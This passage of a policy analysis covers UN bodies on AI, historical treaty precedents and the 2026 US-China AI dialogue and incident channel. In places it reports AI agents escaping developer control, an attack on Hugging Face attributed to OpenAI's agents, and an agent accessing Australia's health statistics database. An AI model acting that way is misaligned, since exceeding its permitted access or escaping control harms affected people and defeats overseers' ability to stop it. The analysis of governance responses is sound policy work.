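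The deadline was probably never realistic, since governments had taken almost a year just to agree on the terms of a panel that cannot recommend anything. A deadline can still help campaigners by giving journalists and members of parliament a date on which to ask what happened. It would be awkward for Ressa and Bengio to ask, because as co-chairs of the Panel they may report evidence that bears on red lines but cannot call for them.

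### Whether study and discussion are enough

Critics can point out that the Assembly has created one body to study AI and another to discuss it, but none to make decisions about it. Both bodies depend on donations and borrowed staff, and neither may consider military AI. Even the Panel's work on chemical and biological misuse excludes military matters.

The process is also slow. The Panel's preliminary report came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact. If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, it doubled between three and five times in that period. Panel members themselves warn that by the time governments have good evidence, it may be too late to act on it.

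Supporters reply that governments need a shared understanding of AI before they can agree on rules. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres called the Panel a "foundational step" and argued that it lets countries take part on an equal footing whatever their technological capacity. According to UN figures that the Panel cites, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not involved in the main discussions on AI governance. They are unlikely to accept rules that a few rich states and companies have written without them. Climate policy is a mixed precedent. Governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992, two years after the first report by the UN's climate scientists, but emissions kept rising for decades afterwards.

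How good this reply is depends on the rule. An incident channel works better the more states join, because an escaped AI agent could cause damage in any of them, so it makes sense to build broad support first. Pre-release tests and limits on the pace of development mainly concern the few countries where frontier developers are based. Those countries could act now, and waiting for 193 governments to share the same evidence would mostly cause delay.

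Universal membership also does not guarantee that the most powerful states will use the forum. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members. China has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart. If both put their effort elsewhere, the governments of the main AI developers could ignore what other states say in the Dialogue.

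### Results on the six-part scale

| Kind of result | Record of the General Assembly on AI, 2024 to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Words on the record | Resolutions 78/265, 78/311 and 79/325; the Global Digital Compact; many speeches; a call for red lines by outsiders |
| Further meetings | A yearly Dialogue and up to two exchanges a year between the Panel's co-chairs and the Assembly |
| Standing body | A Scientific Panel of 40 members, appointed until February 2029 |
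| Money | Gifts from three governments and one foundation; no dedicated UN budget under resolution 79/325 |
| Binding duty | None on states or companies |
| Changed conduct | None that can be traced to the Assembly |

The Panel is a stronger result than the Security Council's informal expert group, because it has a mandate from the whole membership and publishes its work. Whether it changes conduct will depend on others. If a parliament passed a law on outside testing and ministers cited the Panel's findings, that would be good evidence of the Panel's influence. It is too early to expect much evidence of this kind, since the first report came out only a few months ago.

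### What is due in 2027

The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The Panel will present its next annual report there, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. A fuller report than the first is expected, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, which carries a Reuters summary.

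The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. This will be the first text that governments negotiate within the Dialogue. The text will not be binding, but later resolutions could repeat its wording, so the talks are the best opportunity for a safety proposal in the Assembly in 2027. A single sentence on letting outside testers examine frontier models before release would be a realistic goal, though governments may settle for something close to the four points from Geneva.

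These understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Members may also decide then whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. A government could propose allowing the Panel to make recommendations, weakening it or abolishing it. The Assembly did not specify what happens if members reach no decision.

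Two smaller steps could come sooner. First, a donor could provide travel money for poorer countries before May. Zambia found this money missing when it abstained on Russia's draft. Second, a few governments could ask the Scientific Panel for a thematic brief on the control of AI agents in time for the talks in New York. The subjects the Panel has listed for its next briefs include the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control. The list is open, and the Panel has offered to take on new tasks from member states.

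## How UN proposals become binding rules, and where they stall

More than three years after the Security Council first took up AI, neither it nor the General Assembly has imposed a binding duty on AI developers or on the states where they are based. Four earlier proposals give some idea of how long binding rules normally take, and so of whether this is slow.

| Proposal | First presented | Outcome | Time elapsed |
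|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons (Ireland) | General Assembly, October 1958 | Treaty in force, March 1970 | About 11 years |
| Shared control of the deep seabed (Malta) | General Assembly, November 1967 | Convention in force, November 1994 | 27 years |
| Keeping weapons of mass destruction out of private hands (United States) | General Assembly, September 2003 | Security Council resolution 1540, April 2004 | 7 months |
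| Treating climate change as a security risk (United Kingdom; later Ireland and Niger) | Security Council, April 2007 | Russian veto, December 2021 | Nearly 15 years, without a rule |

### Ireland and the nuclear treaty

In October 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the General Assembly to act against the spread of nuclear weapons, which only three countries then had. He withdrew his draft resolution after more delegations abstained on its key paragraph than supported it. He returned with new versions, but the Soviet Union abstained on the one in 1959 and the United States on the one in 1960. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 1665, which called for an agreement in which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire them.

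The word "control" made the text acceptable to the United States, which could keep nuclear weapons on its allies' territory as long as American forces controlled them. But the superpowers then argued for years over whether a planned NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews would break the rule. During the dispute, China tested a bomb in 1964, and both superpowers worried about which country would be next. The United States dropped the fleet, and in August 1967 the two sides presented identical draft treaties with the article on inspections left blank. They filled it in five months later, assigning inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957.

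Ireland kept pressing the idea and supplied the central bargain, but the treaty was agreed only once both superpowers wanted it. Its definition of a nuclear-weapon state, a country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, was also easy to apply. The treaty is still in force, although its members could not reach consensus at their review conference in May 2026, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

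### Malta and the seabed

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, told an Assembly committee that a few advanced countries would soon be able to mine the ocean floor. He proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind, with an international agency to manage it. The Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Pardo lost his post the next year after a change of government in Malta, but by then other developing countries had adopted the cause.

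Governments then expanded the proposal into a negotiation over the whole law of the sea, including fishing and the passage of warships through straits, so that each could trade a loss on one subject for a gain on another. The conference ran from 1973 to 1982 and adopted its convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against, mainly because of the mining rules, which included compulsory technology transfer. Most other industrial countries also delayed ratifying. In July 1994, a few months before the convention came into force, a second agreement removed the terms they disliked most, and they began to join.

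The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law. Developing countries had enough votes to write rules on sharing seabed mining technology, but the countries that owned the technology could wait until the rules changed or ignore them. Sponsors who want the General Assembly to require technology transfer in AI face the same difficulty.

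### Resolution 1540

In a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a new resolution on weapons of mass destruction. The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. It requires every state to pass laws that bar non-state actors, such as terrorists and smugglers, from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the relevant materials and exports.

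The Council's most powerful member sponsored the resolution. It also helped that in February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to having passed nuclear technology to other countries, which showed that a private network could do what the nuclear treaty was meant to stop. It probably mattered more that the five permanent members had already spent months negotiating among themselves and that the resolution placed no limit on their own arsenals.

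Pakistan and others objected to Resolution 1540 because they thought 15 states should not legislate for the rest. The drafters partly addressed this objection by limiting the duties to matters involving non-state actors and defining the main terms in a footnote. They largely avoided verification. A committee collects reports from governments, and almost every state has filed at least one, but the committee has no inspectors. The resolution therefore became law quickly, but its effect depends on how seriously each government takes it.

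### The climate veto

Britain brought climate change to the Security Council in April 2007. Several more debates and a presidential statement in 2011 followed. Germany prepared a draft resolution in 2020 but shelved it because of American opposition. Ireland and Niger tried again in 2021 with 113 co-sponsors. Their text, which set no limits on emissions, would have made climate risks part of the UN's conflict prevention work and asked the Secretary-General for a report within two years.

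On 13 December 2021, 12 members voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Russia's vote vetoed it. Russia and India argued that climate policy belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every country has a seat, and that the Council would turn it into a political weapon. Keeping the request modest did not help the sponsors, because Russia and India objected to the Council taking up the issue.

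Russia makes much the same objection to a broad Council role on AI. Supporters of Council action on climate change had more success when they focused on individual conflicts. In 2017, for example, the Council recognised in a resolution on the Lake Chad region that climate change was contributing to instability there. A sponsor who cannot get a general resolution on AI could try the same approach after an incident in a particular country.

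### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Autonomous weapons are the only AI subject on which governments have long sought a UN treaty. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a call for treaty talks, names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the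 countries that have most notably used the consensus rule to block negotiations.

The parties did reach consensus on a ban in 1995, when they prohibited lasers designed to blind people before any army had deployed them widely. But few armed forces thought they needed such lasers, whereas several major powers now expect autonomous weapons to matter in their next war.

The consensus rule also makes delay easy. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported that the parties' review conference in December 2021 ended with an agreement to keep talking. In 2025 the parties shortened their annual meeting, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

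Meanwhile, a group of government experts worked on what a future agreement might contain. The group dates from 2016, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*). By December 2025 it had provisionally described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)). It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. AFP treated the agreed definition as a first step towards treaty talks (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)).

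### The Assembly votes and the 2026 deadline

In October 2023 António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Within weeks, the parties to the convention gave the expert group a mandate until 2026, but it did not include negotiating a treaty. The group would meet for ten days a year (Stop Killer Robots, *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, 2023), or 30 days in total before the deadline.

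Supporters turned to the General Assembly, where no single state can block a text. After the first committee vote in November 2023, Egypt said that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) gives the results of the first two plenary votes, and the Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the third. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports the committee vote of October 2026.

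| Vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| Plenary, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| Plenary, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completing the experts' work with a view to negotiations |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

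Support hardly fell as the request grew from a report to negotiations, which is an achievement for the sponsors. In 2024, the United States had helped keep treaty talks out of the text and was not among the three countries that voted against it. But in October 2026 it voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, while China abstained. According to a French researcher quoted by Excélsior, China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, but does not say when that would be.

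### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Boursorama's *Accord à la conférence de l'ONU vers un possible encadrement international* reports that Russia objected to the participation of observers, particularly the European Union, before delegates had adopted an agenda, so delegates had to continue in informal sessions. Excélsior had reported that Russia wanted to keep the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference.

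Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The ICRC wanted binding rules drafted within a year, while the United States proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines, according to WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026). Delegates compromised on two years but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

In The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*, the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". A mandate to negotiate would have suggested that governments intended to conclude an agreement, while experts can elaborate a text even if nobody adopts it.

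The parties to the conference set 2028 as the deadline for developing a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments will miss.

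The new mandate still improves on 2021, because the experts now have an instrument to draft. But the consensus rule will apply again in 2028, so any party will be able to block a binding protocol.

### Leaving the consensus forum

Supporters can negotiate a treaty outside the convention. When the convention's parties failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban separately, and they signed a treaty 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China did not join. The treaty seems to have had some influence on non-members, since the United States exported no anti-personnel mines for decades. But in 2024 the United States sent some to Ukraine, and five European countries near Russia have since left the treaty.

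The General Assembly offers another way around a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a conference on the arms trade. The sponsors took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. With 163 votes, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could probably do something similar. The treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. Others could keep building the weapons, although they might find them harder to sell or justify.

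### How far these precedents apply to AI safety

In September 2025 Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged the Security Council to govern AI as it once had nuclear weapons, according to the UN. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came from General Assembly resolutions and superpower talks, with the Council in a minor role. That is encouraging for proposals that start in the Assembly, but it also suggests that an AI agreement will need the United States and China to want much the same thing.

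Governments may find it easier to agree on loss of control than on autonomous weapons. Armies want weapons that can pick their own targets, but hardly any government wants an AI system it cannot stop. Governments disagree over what each should give up to prevent this, because a country that tests its systems or slows down could lose its lead. A rule that burdens each side about equally therefore has a better chance than one that mainly holds back the leader.

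#### Private developers

The nuclear treaty restrained governments that were building or might build weapons themselves. Private companies build most frontier models and sell them for civilian use, so an international rule would have to bind the companies through national law. Resolution 1540, which Morocco wanted to adapt for AI, shows that this is legally possible. But it targeted smugglers and terrorists, whom no government had to defend. AI companies employ voters, pay taxes and supply armies, so their governments would be much more reluctant to accept duties that hurt the companies.

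#### Software that is easy to copy

Nuclear inspectors can count and weigh uranium, and a bomb programme needs large factories, whereas a trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy in hours. Autonomous weapons are also hard to inspect. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told WUWM that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some of them. The difference between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may also be a software update, which an inspector could not see from outside. Anews notes that public information does not always show how much a human was involved in a particular attack. Violations are therefore hard to prove, and campaigners struggle to point to one undeniable event.

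Training a frontier model, however, still takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, many of them in the United States. The nuclear approach of monitoring a scarce input could therefore work for training, but it would do little about a model that has already spread.

#### Fast change

A definition based on computing power or a test score could be out of date before a treaty came into force, given the pace of progress the Scientific Panel describes. The experts in Geneva avoided this problem by describing what a weapon does, without mentioning AI. Negotiators could define loss of control the same way, for example as a system acting outside its authorised limits after its operator has tried to stop it.

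A treaty can also include a procedure for updating its rules. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus, and the new limits bind all of them without further ratification. The United States and China might refuse to let other countries outvote them on AI, but they could accept expert-written testing methods that change every year.

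#### Disputed risk

Hiroshima left no doubt about what a nuclear weapon could do, but governments disagree about how serious the risk of losing control of AI is. This disagreement makes binding rules harder to agree on, though perhaps less than it seems. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They agree that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but still have no treaty on them. In both cases, the cost to the leading producers seems to have mattered at least as much as the evidence.

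An accident can settle part of such a dispute quickly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. Five months later governments adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it came into force that October. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject in 1985, so the drafters already had a text to work from. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far less serious and has not led to anything similar at the UN. Supporters of AI incident notification could still prepare a draft now that defines a reportable incident and sets a deadline for reporting it, so that governments have a text ready if a worse incident occurs.

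## Direct talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The two governments could settle on their own much of what scientists and company heads have asked the UN for. But so far their written agreement is only a few sentences long, and each government published its own version.

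### How two governments open a channel

Direct talks usually begin when two leaders meet and tell their officials to discuss a subject. Each government names an agency to lead, the officials meet in private, and each side publishes its own account, or readout, which does not need the other's approval. If a commitment appears in only one readout, that is weak evidence that both sides made it.

Direct talks between the United States and China require agreement from only two governments. Because the talks are private, the governments can discuss a weakness in a model that neither would describe in the Security Council. They can also move quickly. The General Assembly took eleven months to agree on the terms of its two AI bodies, while the United States and China announced their incident channel within a week of their officials' first session on AI.

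Direct talks exclude other states, and without a detailed public text, outsiders cannot tell whether a party has broken its commitments. They also depend heavily on the leaders involved. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes President Trump, who has two years left in office, telling President Xi Jinping that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

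Scientists and campaigners have no formal way into such talks, which have no equivalent of the Security Council's rule on inviting speakers. Their best route is probably to give the lead agency a short draft its officials can use, or to try out wording at unofficial meetings between experts from both countries.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Fudan University traces the talks to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, where Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Officials met in Geneva six months later.

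Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts led by officials from the White House and the State Department, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks, much like earlier climate talks, as another way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry. The meeting ended without a joint statement, and no second round followed under Biden.

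In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts, so neither can easily deny it. But they did not agree on a way to verify it, and it required little of them because neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* nevertheless describes the statement as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new dialogue.

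The Geneva channel did not continue after the American president changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to who staffed it. A new channel would probably last longer if each government assigned a permanent office to run it.

### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and that their governments would start a dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

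The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that he doubted the two countries would be holding discussions if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to start from American best practices and values and "roll those out to the world".

Officials took another four months to meet. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry says the two men lead the AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for trade talks and held its first session during that round, which ended on 23 September (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

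Assigning the AI dialogue to the trade negotiators avoids the mismatch of the Geneva talks. Bessent and He meet regularly and can reach their presidents quickly. But neither runs an agency that specialises in testing AI models, and the dialogue is now scheduled alongside talks on tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths. A breakdown in the trade talks could easily end the AI talks too.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington that ended on 25 September. The two presidents seemed to want different things. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

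### The September texts, line by line

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The texts agree on nearly everything but use different names for the subject.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
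| Scope | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The commitments are modest. "Exchanging views" obliges the two sides only to talk, and the agreement to establish a channel has no deadline. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other.

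The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term SI. China did not confirm this. Its foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The difference could matter if a future agreement covered only "SI incidents". Outside the Trump administration, superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that no existing system qualifies. A one-line definition stating that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent this.

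In a related promise on military communications, the two countries agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on preventing and handling crises between their armed forces, according to China's readout in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI system that disrupted a military network might fall under either arrangement, so officials would need to decide in advance which communication line to use.

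### Bessent's account of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

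In September he had suggested that later talks might produce protocols for critical threats, such as autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). Together with testing, these topics cover most of what Dario Amodei asked of the Security Council that month, but not the pace of development.

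Exchanging practices is much weaker than adopting a common standard, because each side can describe its tests and then change nothing. But an exchange could help the two countries develop a standard later. If American and Chinese testers found that they measured a model's hacking ability in similar ways, a later agreement could refer to that method. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November, argued that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system.

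### Shenzhen and the understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout attributes this to Xi alone, but describes an action plan for the wider relationship as something "the two sides agreed". Some news reports nevertheless presented the AI sentence as a joint pledge. The United States did not publish its own account in the first days after the meeting.

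Bessent went further in an interview with CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that SI makes, and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If accurate, this is the two countries' broadest understanding on military AI, since the Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons.

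The reported agreement on military AI rests on Bessent's oral account alone. VOA reported the following week that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The two leaders did issue a written declaration that day with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). They may have run out of time to draft a text on military AI, or China may have understood the conversation differently. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, proposals should cite it only as Bessent's report of the meeting.

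Even as Bessent described it, the understanding can be interpreted loosely. A person who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved", and a single drone strike might not count as "major". The understanding is therefore compatible with the American vote against treaty talks on autonomous weapons three weeks earlier, and with China's abstention. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also noted a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start or escalate a war. Officials could work on such scenarios before the presidents next meet.

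### The chip controls of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempts companies with American headquarters and took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

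The dispute did not stop the talks. China's readout did not mention chips but kept the sentence on AI safety. An economist quoted by The Straits Times thinks Beijing blames the new rule on divisions within the American administration and therefore wants to stay close to Trump. The continued talks suggest that the two governments can discuss AI risks while competing over hardware. But they have agreed to so little that neither has yet had to make a real sacrifice for the dialogue.

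Bessent leads the dialogue, and his department helped draft the latest controls, so the two sides could trade concessions on chips for concessions on safety. This might produce a quicker deal, but it could also lead both sides to expect something in return for safety measures. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, believes the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. If Chinese officials share that view, they will check any American testing proposal for a hidden attempt to slow China down.

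US export controls on advanced chips also make it harder to verify an agreement on the training of frontier models. Counting these chips would be one of the few practical ways to check compliance, but China is less likely to accept that method while the United States withholds the same chips to slow China's progress.

### The state of the dialogue before the Miami summit

The United States and China have held at least one working session of the dialogue, if their exchanges in September count. China's commerce ministry says they do, and the White House implied the same by referring to the "next exchange", although some news reports described the session planned for November as the first. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had set that session for 27 November and that their teams had discussed its agenda and participants. Whether it took place is unconfirmed,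 and anyone relying on it would need a readout from each side.

There is no public evidence that the incident channel operates. Bessent did not say in his speech whether it did, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The talks have produced public statements and further meetings, but no binding duty and no known change in conduct.

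Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Trade will probably take up much of the meeting, because their countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump said on 20 November that they could work together on safeguards for SI, but neither government has promised an AI agreement in Miami. Two named contact offices and a published definition of an incident would be a realistic result. Another general statement on human control would add little to what Xi has already said in Washington and Shenzhen.

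### What an incident channel needs

Two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union offer a model. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct communications link between their capitals.

The hotline began as a teleprinter link, despite its popular image as a red telephone. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think. An annex to the memorandum specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment. Each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The link opened ten weeks after the signing, and operators tested it around the clock. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft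 were flying to help a damaged American ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flight for an intervention.

The 1963 memorandum let the leaders decide what was worth a message. The accidents agreement of September 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. Each side had to do the same if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. Each also had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Both also promised to maintain their own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

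| Requirement | Hotline, 1963 | Accidents agreement, 1971 | US-China AI channel, on public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Left to the leaders | Possible detonations, unexplained warning signals and certain planned launches | "Incidents", without a definition |
| Contact point | A terminal in each capital | Mainly the hotline | Unknown |
| Time limit | Prompt delivery to the leader | Immediate notice of incidents; advance notice of launches | "Prompt" warnings, according to Bessent |
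| Protection of secrets | Coding equipment that did not expose either side's own methods | No duty to reveal weapon designs | Unknown |

The events that had to be reported under the 1971 agreement translate fairly well to AI. A government could report a system that has escaped its developer's control and may reach the other country, an attack of unknown origin that AI agents seem to be carrying out, or a planned test that the other side might mistake for an attack. The threshold for reporting is harder to set. If it is too low, serious alerts will be lost among reports of routine software faults, and if it is too high, nobody will ever use the channel. Negotiators could test a draft definition on the attack on Hugging Face by asking whether OpenAI's agents would have triggered an alert if the platform had been Chinese.

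The contact point must be an office that is staffed at all hours and able to act on the alerts it receives. A working line is not enough, because the other side may refuse to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI agreement should therefore require the receiving side to acknowledge each alert.

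Because private companies run most frontier models, a government can only pass on what a developer has told it. Unless each country requires its developers to report incidents to its own government, the channel may go unused while a company investigates.

A developer may need days to investigate what its agents did, so requiring a short alert within hours, even if the cause is still unknown, and a fuller report within days would work better than a single deadline. Both deadlines should run from when the developer first suspects an incident, because waiting for certainty would reward developers for investigating slowly.

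The wish to protect secrets is the strongest reason for either side not to send an alert. A detailed alert might reveal how to repeat the attack. The sender could limit it to what the other side's defenders need, such as which systems are at risk, how to recognise and block the intruder, and whether it is still active. The developer would not have to hand over the model or explain how it was trained. The two governments could also agree that sending an alert is not an admission of legal responsibility, which would give their lawyers less reason to delay it.

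A government could abuse the channel by launching a cyberattack and then reporting that an AI agent had escaped. The government receiving the alert should therefore use the technical information without having to accept the explanation. Even a dishonest alert might help it limit the damage.

### Whether the talks help the UN or replace it

One argument for bilateral talks is that they make UN action possible, since the UN can do little about frontier AI if either country objects. The superpowers also had to agree before the nuclear treaty was possible. In 2024, the United States and China each supported the other's AI resolution in the General Assembly. If they now agreed on what counts as an AI incident, other states could adopt their definition and avoid years of argument. China presents bilateral talks and UN governance as compatible. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" and,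 on the same occasion, asked for a central UN role in AI governance, according to The Express Tribune.

One argument against direct talks is that a private channel could give both governments the warnings they most want and leave them less reason to accept duties towards anyone else. Australia, whose health statistics database an OpenAI agent accessed, would not receive alerts through such a channel. Trump portrays the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, and at the Shenzhen summit he again rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The two countries might also agree on rules that suit them both, such as notifying each other of accidents while leaving the pace of development alone.

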